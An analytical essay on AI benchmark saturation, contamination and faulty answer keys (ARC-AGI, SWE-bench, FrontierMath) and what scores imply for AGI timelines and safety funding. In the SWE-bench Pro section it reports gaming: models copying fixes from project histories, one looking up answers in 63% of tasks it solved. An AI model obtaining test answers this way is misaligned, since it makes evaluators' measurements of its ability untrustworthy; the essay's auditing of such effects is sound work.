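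The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* that the released model was smaller and had a different architecture. It also used less computation and could process images. OpenAI had tuned the model for conversation and said it was not trained directly on ARC tasks. Because so much changed at once, the drop from 76% does not show how much of the December score came from practice on the training set. At its medium setting, the released o3 still did much better than earlier systems that wrote a single chain of reasoning, which had clustered around 30%.

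The December announcement accurately described what OpenAI could do with few limits on computation, but it was a bad guide to what customers would have four months later. That is a problem for anyone using benchmark scores to plan. It matters less to someone worried about what a developer might do with its own models, since a developer can spend far more per task than a customer would.

### The price fell quickly

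ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task, so o3-preview was more expensive than a person even when the model made only 6 attempts at each task. But Chollet expected its costs to fall dramatically over the following months and years, and he advised readers to plan for AI that could compete with human work on such tasks "within a fairly short timeline".

| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task |
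|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

The figures for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, come from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). ARC Prize announced the GPT-5.2 Pro result in a post that Willison quotes, and the Gemini 3.1 Pro result in a post that Zvi quotes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

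The fairest comparison is between the two scores of about 75%, where the cost fell by a factor of more than 50 in eleven months. ARC Prize's claim of a 390-fold improvement in a year and the ratio of nearly 9,000 between o3-preview and Gemini 3.1 Pro both start from the 1,024-attempt run. They overstate the trend because that run used so much computation to gain its last 12 points.

Either way, Chollet's forecast came true little more than a year later, when a commercial model matched the individual human testers for about a tenth of what ARC Prize had paid people. Some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with the benchmark. Chollet and colleagues think that reasoning models still depend on how well their training covers a subject, and that this has led to new forms of contamination, even on tests with private questions. They also found that Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1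 task with 96 tokens of reasoning, whereas o3-preview had used an average of 335,000 tokens per task across its 6 attempts. One task isn't enough to establish why Gemini 3 Pro needed so many fewer tokens.

### How forecasters moved

AGI timelines shortened in early 2025. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, written for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) attributes this mainly to the first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which seemed able to do many things that earlier models had failed badly at. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected "a country of geniuses in a data centre" within two to three years. All three had a commercial interest in such forecasts, and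 they had much more evidence than the ARC score. OpenAI had also announced records in mathematics and programming on the same day as the ARC result, so the effect of ARC-AGI-1 alone cannot be isolated.

Nikola Jurkovic wrote in his planning advice that o3 had not changed his mind much, because his timelines were already short. He also listed the benchmark scores he expected if AGI was three years away. He cautioned that even those scores would not be strong evidence for his view, because there was such a large gap between benchmark results and real-world effects.

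Later in 2025, many forecasts for AGI moved back to later dates. The date on the forecasting site Metaculus went from July 2031 at the start of the year to November 2033 by the following January. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research from about 25% to about 15% by the start of 2029, and from about 50% to 45% by the start of 2033. His main evidence was METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. This length had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, which was faster than before, but he had thought an even faster rate quite possible. He noted that the data also fitted a one-time jump when o3 was released, followed by progress closer to the old rate.

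Wiblin identified two main disappointments. Developers had trained reasoning models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, and many people hoped the skill would carry over to work without such checks, but most of it did not. A model that had become much better at mathematics still could not reliably book a flight. He also thought more than two-thirds of the models' improvement came from longer thinking, which could not keep increasing at that rate because there were not enough chips. The o3-preview result is an extreme example of this worry, though it came before the large fall in costs.

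The mood had already changed again by the time Wiblin published. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), recorded that July, he moved his own estimate earlier by about a year. Useful AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had arrived about a year before he might have expected. AI companies' revenue had grown faster than almost anyone had anticipated, and Anthropic reported that AI was significantly speeding up its research. He also partly withdrew his argument about thinking time, after a Redwood Research analysis found that AI's cost on METR's tasks had stayed at about 3% of the human cost as the tasks became longer.

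Others changed their views on similar evidence. The programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and two months later, after trying newer ones, wrote that they were transforming his profession. In March 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher working for the US government, wrote in a personal capacity that existing trends were consistent with timelines of one to four years. He thought there were no longer strong quantitative signs that transformative AI was *not* coming soon, which is a weaker claim than saying it is coming.

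### Which readings held up

Chollet's interpretation has held up best. Reasoning models were a real advance, they became cheap quickly, and o3 was not AGI. In January 2026 he and his colleagues still ranked the invention of reasoning models with that of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. They were also more specific than before, saying that the advance applies to subjects that the training data covers well and where there is some way to check answers. This limit is similar to what Wiblin found had disappointed people in 2025.

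People who dismissed the result because of its cost were right that the run was expensive, but they didn't anticipate that costs would fall. Training for the benchmark may also have inflated the score, as others suspected, but this mattered less once publicly available models were scoring higher.

The o3 score was weak evidence that AGI would arrive within a few years. That forecast may still prove correct, since the two to three years Amodei gave have not yet passed. People disagreed mainly about whether reasoning would carry over to messy work with no clear answer, and success on grid puzzles with one correct solution was very little evidence either way. When people shortened their timelines again in 2026, it was largely because of evidence from agents doing real work.

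The score gave safety funders in January 2025 a good reason to pay for tests of reasoning models running with large amounts of compute, which would have been useful on almost any timeline. It did not justify closing a ten-year programme. A funder who closed one because of the mood that winter would have seen the Metaculus date pushed back by more than two years within twelve months.

Strictly speaking, ARC-AGI-1 was not yet saturated when it had this influence, because o3-preview was still far ahead of other language models. It became saturated in 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* (2026) lists ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between June and November, all scoring exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and most scoring above 90% on ARC-AGI-2. Wiblin's review in July 2026 covered seven pieces of evidence about timelines, and ARC-AGI-1 was not among them.

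## How long hard tests last, and what an unsolved test shows

A safety funder might put off work that assumes short timelines because AI systems still fail a well-known test. This is reasonable only if hard tests usually stay unsolved for a long time, or if failing them shows that AI lacks something it would need to be dangerous.

### Sixty benchmarks and a saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues gathered candidate benchmarks from widely cited papers and from 61 reports that developers such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba published between January 2022 and November 2025. They excluded tests that had images, unclear scoring or no reasonably current results. The 60 benchmarks they kept were between 1 and 114 months old.

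For each benchmark they took the five best models and compared the gap between first and fifth place with its standard error, which is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance if the models faced a new set of similar questions. If s₁ is the best score, s₅ the fifth-best and m the effective number of questions, then:

SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

The saturation index S equals 1 when the first- and fifth-ranked models are tied, and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of at least 0.7 high and at least 0.9 very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

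Akhtar and colleagues set a test's effective number of questions at the square root of the real number, so a test with 400 questions counts as having 20. They did this because a few of their benchmarks had hundreds of thousands of questions and would otherwise almost automatically have looked unsaturated.

Suppose the best model scores 92% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 90%. The standard error is about 0.090, R is 0.22 and the index S is about 0.95. If the scores are instead 10% and 9%, the standard error is 0.093, R is 0.11 and S is about 0.99. S is higher in the second case, even though the best model fails nine out of ten questions.

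This happens because the formula measures only whether the leaders are close together. The definition behind it also requires them to be near the ceiling, but Akhtar and colleagues set the ceiling at the best score so far, which the leader always matches. LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 although its best models score around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe that as probable stagnation. Their 29 benchmarks therefore include some on which progress has stalled and some that AI has more or less solved.

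The categories also depend heavily on the square-root adjustment. If all 400 questions in the first example counted in full, the index would drop from 0.95 to 0.38, which is only moderate saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change to their real data, just 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92), so it is more trustworthy than the headline finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated.

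### What makes a test last

By this measure, 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous two years were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The paper's abstract says that saturation increases with age, but this trend was not statistically significant. Age and test size did stand out as predictors in a separate analysis that considered many properties at once. For planning, the high figure for young benchmarks matters more than the trend. However, it does not give a typical lifetime, because Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation at one point in time and did not follow each test from release.

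Tests with more questions had lower index values. This is partly due to the formula, since larger tests have smaller standard errors, but larger tests are also better at separating models with similar scores.

Many test designers keep their questions private to make their tests last longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private tests, and they advise against relying on secrecy alone. The advice is sensible, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private, far too few to show whether secrecy helps.

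Tests written by experts resisted saturation somewhat better than others of similar age. The paper cites ARC-AGI as a test that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. Leading models scored above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in the year the paper appeared.

### The harder tests that followed

Designers usually respond to saturation by building a harder test. The table tracks three of these harder tests. Whenever the questions change, the new scores can't simply be treated as a continuation of the old ones.

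| Benchmark | Early result | Later result | Change of questions | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Under 3% (o3, April 2025) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) | New puzzles in the format of ARC-AGI-1 | Little room left |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Games instead of puzzles; a preview ran in July 2025 | Open under ARC Prize's standard conditions |
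| Humanity's Last Exam | Under 10% (leading models, January 2025) | Five best models spread over 11.4 points (Akhtar and colleagues' data) | A new version, HLE-Diamond, exists | Retired from one major index |

Models went from solving almost none of ARC-AGI-2 to solving nearly all of it in about fifteen months. People find it harder than ARC-AGI-1. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that the average tester scored 60%, although panels of testers could solve every task. A model that scores 90% therefore does much better than an average person on this test.

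Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* lists four leading models at the benchmark's launch in March 2026, all scoring below 0.4%. By July, Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 then reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In early September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for OpenAI's new model, or 99.9% with OpenAI's own method of preserving the model's reasoning between moves.

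Part of this steepness comes from the scoring rule. The rule squares the penalty for extra moves and, as *Schema* (2026) sets out, gives more weight to later levels of a game, so that level six counts six times as much as level one. A model that finishes only the first three levels of a six-level game scores 1.1% if it needs five times as many moves as a person, 7.1% if it needs twice as many, and 28.6% if it needs the same number. Its score can therefore rise 25-fold even though it gets no further in the game. Because a model could score near zero despite considerable partial success, a reader in March could not tell from the headline figure how close the models were.

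The preview of ARC-AGI-3 also shows why scores from different question sets can't be compared directly. Its best AI entry, a small program that learned by trial and error, scored 12.58% in 2025. Plotting that score alongside the 0.37% from the full test would misleadingly suggest that AI had become much worse at games.

Humanity's Last Exam still separated the leading models well when Akhtar and colleagues collected their data, with a saturation index of only 0.22. By late October 2026, Artificial Analysis had replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in its index of AI ability. The company's explanation of that index, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, listed the original as a "legacy" evaluation, along with GPQA Diamond and earlier versions of three tests in the current index. A company can retire a test before it is saturated, but a low score on HLE-Diamond would not mean that the original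 exam had become hard again.

Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists nine tests from the launch graphs for GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November. Neither ARC-AGI nor Humanity's Last Exam is among them. Companies choose such graphs to flatter their models, so the list is better evidence of which tests still help sell a model than of which ones are solved.

### The case for relaxing while a hard test stands

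An AI system that fails an advanced chemistry exam might just have read too little chemistry. Failing a game that most people pick up in a few minutes looks more serious. The game requires no special knowledge, so on this view, failing it shows that the system lacks a general ability that people have.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey, concludes from the preview of ARC-AGI-3 that systems that do well on fixed puzzles still "lack the autonomous learning capabilities central to human intelligence". In the preview, more than 1,200 people completed over 3,900 games, while the best AI entry scored less than 13%. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) similarly said that training language models on enormous amounts of text, the usual first step in building them, "has plateaued on true generalization".

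An experiment with Duke University supports them. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with software that people had built by hand for the purpose, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. The model needed a person to work out the strategy first. The interface was not the obstacle, since the model could evidently perceive the screen and choose valid moves.

These writers were describing AI and did not advise anyone to cut safety work, but a funder could use their findings to argue for cuts as follows. AI that does most human intellectual work would have to learn unfamiliar tasks as it works. Present systems cannot do this even in a simple game, so at least one major invention is still missing. Major inventions are rare, and until this one appears, she can safely move money from emergency measures to slower research.

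ARC-AGI-1 supports the first half of this reasoning. People who said that larger models lacked something were right, but they could not have known that reasoning models would supply it before the end of 2024. A low test score can show that models lack an ability, but it is hardly any evidence that they will lack it for long.

The funder also has to assume that AI can't be dangerous without the missing ability. Alberto was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on games he found reasonably easy, when OpenAI said the same model had "autonomously post-trained" a smaller one. That means it carried out the later stages of the smaller model's training by itself. If OpenAI's claim is accurate, a system can do badly at unfamiliar games and already be useful for building AI. The low score should not have much reassured someone who worries mainly about automated AI research or cyberattacks.

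### Questions that designers chose because models fail them

Suppose a designer has 1,000 questions, the best available model answers 800 of them correctly, and the designer publishes only the 200 it missed. That model scores 0% on the new test, although its ability has not changed. Another model with the same overall ability but different weaknesses would do noticeably better, and the next model may soon answer many of the 200.

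Real designers do something like this because a test that every model passes on its first day is useless for comparing them. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam tried candidate questions on the leading models of the time and rejected those the models could answer. ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-2 around tasks that people could do but that were "still out of reach for AI". In November 2026, Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong.

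A very low score at launch is therefore mostly a result of how the designer chose the questions, and is weak evidence of the general level of AI. Still, if a person can do a task without training and a leading model can't, they differ in some way that may matter. But a thousand people searching for such tasks will find some even if very few exist. Judging how much AI still lacks requires knowing how long they had to search, which designers rarely report.

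### How quickly the reassurance expired

Suppose a funder decided in March 2026, based on ARC-AGI-3, that she had time, and that she needed a year to close one programme, recruit different staff and start another. The leading score passed 60% less than six months later, so the evidence for her decision would no longer have held by the time she finished acting on it. ARC-AGI-2 lasted fifteen months, only three months longer than she would have needed to make the change.

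According to Semafor, Chollet said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. To be consistent, people who cited the low scores in the spring as a reason to relax should have treated the high scores in the autumn as a reason not to.

ARC Prize did change its assessment, calling GPT-6 Astra a step change in what leading models can do and "meaningful progress towards generalization", though not AGI, since the games have fixed rules and goals that the real world lacks. It also admitted it had been wrong to expect, before the launch, that AI would keep needing many more moves than people even in games it could finish. With OpenAI's method of preserving its reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels. The median is easier to beat than the baseline The Decoder described at launch, which was the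 second-best of ten first-time players. Even so, the result removed the difference between people and AI that ARC Prize had expected to last longest.

Some evidence suggests that the scores rose faster than the underlying ability. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so the company could have trained it on similar games. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well when a game used common mechanics, but worse than the older model when a game combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this fits training on the genre, although his test can't show how Anthropic trained the model. A funder who discounts the July score for this reason should be equally sceptical of the March scores, which may have been low partly because the format was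 new to the models.

### Experts have expected too little

Relaxing while a hard test remains unsolved is riskier because experts have trouble predicting when AI will solve it. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament that included four questions about AI performance, three on benchmarks and one on winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute later found that experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and that superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, had given them about 10%.

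Four questions are a small sample, and they are not independent, since the same advance in AI reasoning helps with most of them. Forecasters also sometimes overestimate progress. The score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was lower than most had predicted. Even so, the tournament is a reason not to treat expert surprise as unlikely. A funder who feels less urgency because specialists expect a test to last several years is relying on the kind of judgement that proved wrong in the tournament.

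For ARC-AGI-3, the crude method of extending the line on the chart did better than the designers' theory. In July 2026 Alberto remarked, half in jest, that this method predicted saturation by the end of the year. Astra's results came about two months later. One success does not make extrapolation reliable, especially when the scoring rule turns small gains in efficiency into large gains in points, but it suggests that a steep recent rise deserves more weight than a low current score.

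### What a standing test can still show

The value of an unsolved test as evidence depends on how surprising it is that nobody has solved it. The funder discussed earlier puts a 20% chance on dangerous capability being near. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new test has an 85% chance of surviving its first six months if danger is near and 95% if it is not. If the test survives, her estimate falls only to about 18%. Now suppose that a test has survived three years of hard work by developers, and that she gave it a 20% chance of lasting that long if danger is near and 60% if it is not. Her estimate falls to about 8%, which is a good reason to spend somewhat less on emergencies. The tests that get the most publicity for being unsolved are usually new, so their survival should change her estimate the least.

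She must also believe that success on the test is closely connected with the danger. If she is worried about an AI that writes malicious software, three years of failure at a certain type of visual puzzle would mean little to her.

An unsolved test is much better evidence about particular current weaknesses. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got between 96% and 98% right on a single attempt, which looks like saturation, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, on repeated attempts and on close variants of the same task. Almost three-quarters of the remaining wrong answers involved visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

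This finding can help someone decide whether to let an AI system work unsupervised. If a job has twenty steps and the system gets each one right 97% of the time, with independent errors, it completes the job without a mistake only 54% of the time. But the finding gives little reason to assume the weakness will last, since Google says leading models had made significant progress on these tasks in the previous six months. Unreliability also offers limited protection against misuse, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may need to succeed only once.

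A test on which the best scores are still well below the maximum also continues to measure progress. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported a best score of 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, where the previous version of the same model had scored 56.3%. On AutomationBench, which covers routine business tasks, the best score was 53.9%. A funder can't work out from either figure how many months she has before AI can do such work dependably, but she can write down what she expects the next models to score and bring her plans forward if they score much higher.

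## Audits of test questions: leaks, errors and developers' access

In 2026, audits of two leading coding benchmarks and of FrontierMath gave reasons to doubt two assumptions behind funders' use of benchmark scores. Funders who treat a high score as a warning assume that the system worked out the answers itself, while those reassured by a low score assume that the test marks correct answers as correct.

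### How questions leak, and how to find out

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a system's training data. The simplest form is a verbatim copy. Developers train language models on huge collections of web pages and code, which may include a published benchmark or a discussion that quotes it. A paraphrase or translation can help a model almost as much, but is harder to find because a search for matching text will miss it. Training on similar material, as o3 did with practice tasks for ARC-AGI, is a milder case. Like a student who works through past papers, the model learns something, but its score may overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar test.

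Researchers can look for a leak by writing new questions that closely match the old ones and comparing models' scores on the two sets. The best-known early example is GSM1k, a 2024 set of school arithmetic problems modelled on an older public set. Some models scored noticeably lower on the new problems, but the leading models' scores hardly dropped. The method depends on the two sets being equally hard, which is difficult to guarantee.

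Another way to check for leaks is to alter a question so that a memorised answer no longer works. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a small test of this kind. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a FrontierMath problem by the mathematician Joel Hass, he suggested a different and harder version, and the model solved that too. This is good evidence that the model had not just memorised the answer to that problem, but weak evidence about the other problems. A lower score on altered questions isn't proof of a leak, because models can be unreliable on questions they have never seen.

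Researchers can also compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. A much lower score on the later questions suggests that the earlier ones leaked, unless the later ones are harder. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a test that doesn't need this comparison because it uses 68 mathematical problems that were open when Epoch AI chose them. A system has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, so there is no answer key to leak. As of 29 October 2026, the latest published cutoff of any model Epoch AI had tested was June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the problems. Ruling out leaks this way relies on developers reporting their cutoffs accurately, and it will stop working for the solved problems once newer models train on the published proofs.

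Test designers can make leaks easier to trace by putting a canary string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file of the benchmark. Developers can then filter out any document that contains the string before training. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on a file that contained it. But the filter misses copies if someone has removed the string, and a model that can't recite it may still have seen the questions.

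### Memorised fixes and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 public Python projects. The system sees a description of the problem and the code before the repair, but not the tests its changes must pass. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and kept 500. OpenAI explained in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* that it wanted to avoid both underestimating and overestimating what its models could do in important risk categories.

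By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the tasks were responsible. The company selected the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

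In 49 of these, the hidden tests depended on details missing from the description. One test required a new function called "get_annotation", so a working repair that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three. The remaining 7 had other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, so it is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. If correct repairs failed on all of them, the highest possible score for a model that repaired everything correctly would be about 84%, only three points above the record. The slow progress might therefore have mostly reflected the limits of the test, rather than a levelling off in AI coding ability.

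OpenAI also found that some answers had leaked. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter missing from the description, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. All three could reproduce details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote out an exact fix from a short hint, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash recalled a fix from the task's ID alone.

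These examples prove that leaks happened in models from three companies, but they don't show how much the leaks raised each model's score. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen in training, but it did not quantify the overall effect.

Leaks raise scores, while tests that reject correct answers lower them. A rough formula shows the combined effect:

score = (1 − b) × p + l

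Here b is the share of questions on which a correct answer fails, p is the share of the sound questions that the system can answer by itself, and l is the share of all questions that it gets right only because of a leak. If b is 16.4%, p is 80% and leaks add 6.2 points, the equivalent of 31 tasks out of 500, the score is about 73%. A system with no leaked answers would need to solve about 87% of the sound questions to get the same score. Faulty questions lower the score and leaks raise it, so the two partly cancel, but nobody can tell from the score alone which of these systems produced it.

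### The replacement had similar problems

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark by Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The same questioning had revealed fewer and milder leaks in that benchmark, and no model could recite a complete fix.

The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* objected, based on an audit of 100 random tasks. The most common fault was that tests were too lenient. One task required that users be able to register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. Another task's tests were wrong, so a correct solution would fail. The Center for AI Safety nevertheless adopted SWE-bench Pro for its public dashboard, partly to "ground AI safety discussions", according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

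OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that leading models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher and able to run the code confirmed faults in 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five per task, confirmed faults in 249 (34.1%).

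The two reviews differed most on lenient tests. The engineers named these as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%. Lenient tests raise scores because incomplete solutions can pass. The other faults, which affect about 25% of the benchmark, mostly make correct solutions fail. If they always did, a system working honestly could score at most about 75%, but the best model had already scored 80.3%. Models may have guessed some of the unstated requirements or had access to the original fixes.

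There is evidence for the second explanation. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied answers from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Answers can leak this way during the test even if the model never saw them in training. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) describes an experiment by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools and its own models. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor blocked the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score dropped from 87.1% to 73.0%.

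The model had looked up the fix for tasks worth about 55 of its original 87 points, but its score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer do so. It could apparently solve most of those tasks without help, so correcting the score by subtracting all of them would have badly underestimated the model.

### Errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath's designers kept nearly all its problems private, which protects against verbatim leaks but lets few outsiders check the answers. According to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI released a second version that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a combined 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 338 remaining problems, including 43 in the hardest group, Tier 4.

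Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores were higher across the board on the corrected version, while model rankings were similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

Before the correction, models probably had much less room to improve their scores on the test than it seemed. Epoch AI changed or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3. If correct answers to all 128 would have been marked wrong, the highest possible score was about 57%. If only a third of the 300 problems had fatal errors, it was about 67%. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on those tiers earlier in the year, which may have been most of the achievable score. An organisation that planned to act when a model reached 90% on the uncorrected test might never have acted, however capable the models became.

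In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI had estimated that models of that generation would solve less than 70% of the problems, even if a problem counted as solved when any one of many runs solved it. Errors in the answer key probably account for some of that limit, but Fable 5's score of 87% does not show how much, because Fable 5 was also a much newer model.

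### What OpenAI owned and could see

FrontierMath also raised the question of whether a developer should have access to a test of its own models. Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024, with problems from more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of them; no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that most of the mathematicians had believed only Epoch AI would use their work.

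Epoch AI then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that was still being finalised, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else.

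The contract also required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before revealing the company's involvement. Epoch AI could tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but it had not done so systematically, and many did not know. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said it should have pushed harder for openness from the start.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out problems. Search Engine Journal quoted him as promising that this test would be "airtight", with problems chosen at random.

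The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reported. Earlier access to the questions is a poor explanation for the gap between this score and the one OpenAI announced in December, since OpenAI could see most of the problems in both cases. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computation or a different selection of problems. The released model also differed from the one announced in December. Results for a smaller model, o3-mini, differed just as much, with OpenAI reporting over 32% and Epoch AI 11%, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*.

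Epoch AI later reported separate results for problems with solutions OpenAI had and problems with solutions it didn't have. The table combines figures from Epoch AI, including those in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, all from before the error correction.

| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
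| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

If OpenAI had trained its models on the solutions, they would probably have done better on the problems whose solutions it had. On Tier 4 they did worse on those problems every time. The withheld problems may just be easier, in which case the comparison could hide a modest advantage. Epoch AI could check this by running models from Anthropic and Google on the same two groups of problems. If those models also did much better on the withheld problems, the difference would come from the problems rather than from OpenAI's access.

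On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on those whose solutions were withheld. The difference is not statistically significant, but with only 53 withheld solutions, the 95% range runs from about 5 points lower to 25 points higher, which does not rule out a large advantage. Withholding solutions is also a weaker safeguard on these tiers, because OpenAI has the text of every problem and could pay mathematicians to solve them. On Tier 4, OpenAI cannot see the withheld problems.

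### Discounting a score without assuming cheating

A company that keeps a promise not to train on a test can still benefit from access to it. It can use the questions to choose between versions of a model, adjust the software around it, or decide what kinds of training material to buy. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good versions, and each score varies independently by chance with a standard error of 2 points. The highest score will on average be almost 4 points above the versions' true level. The company will probably announce that score, even though nobody has done anything dishonest.

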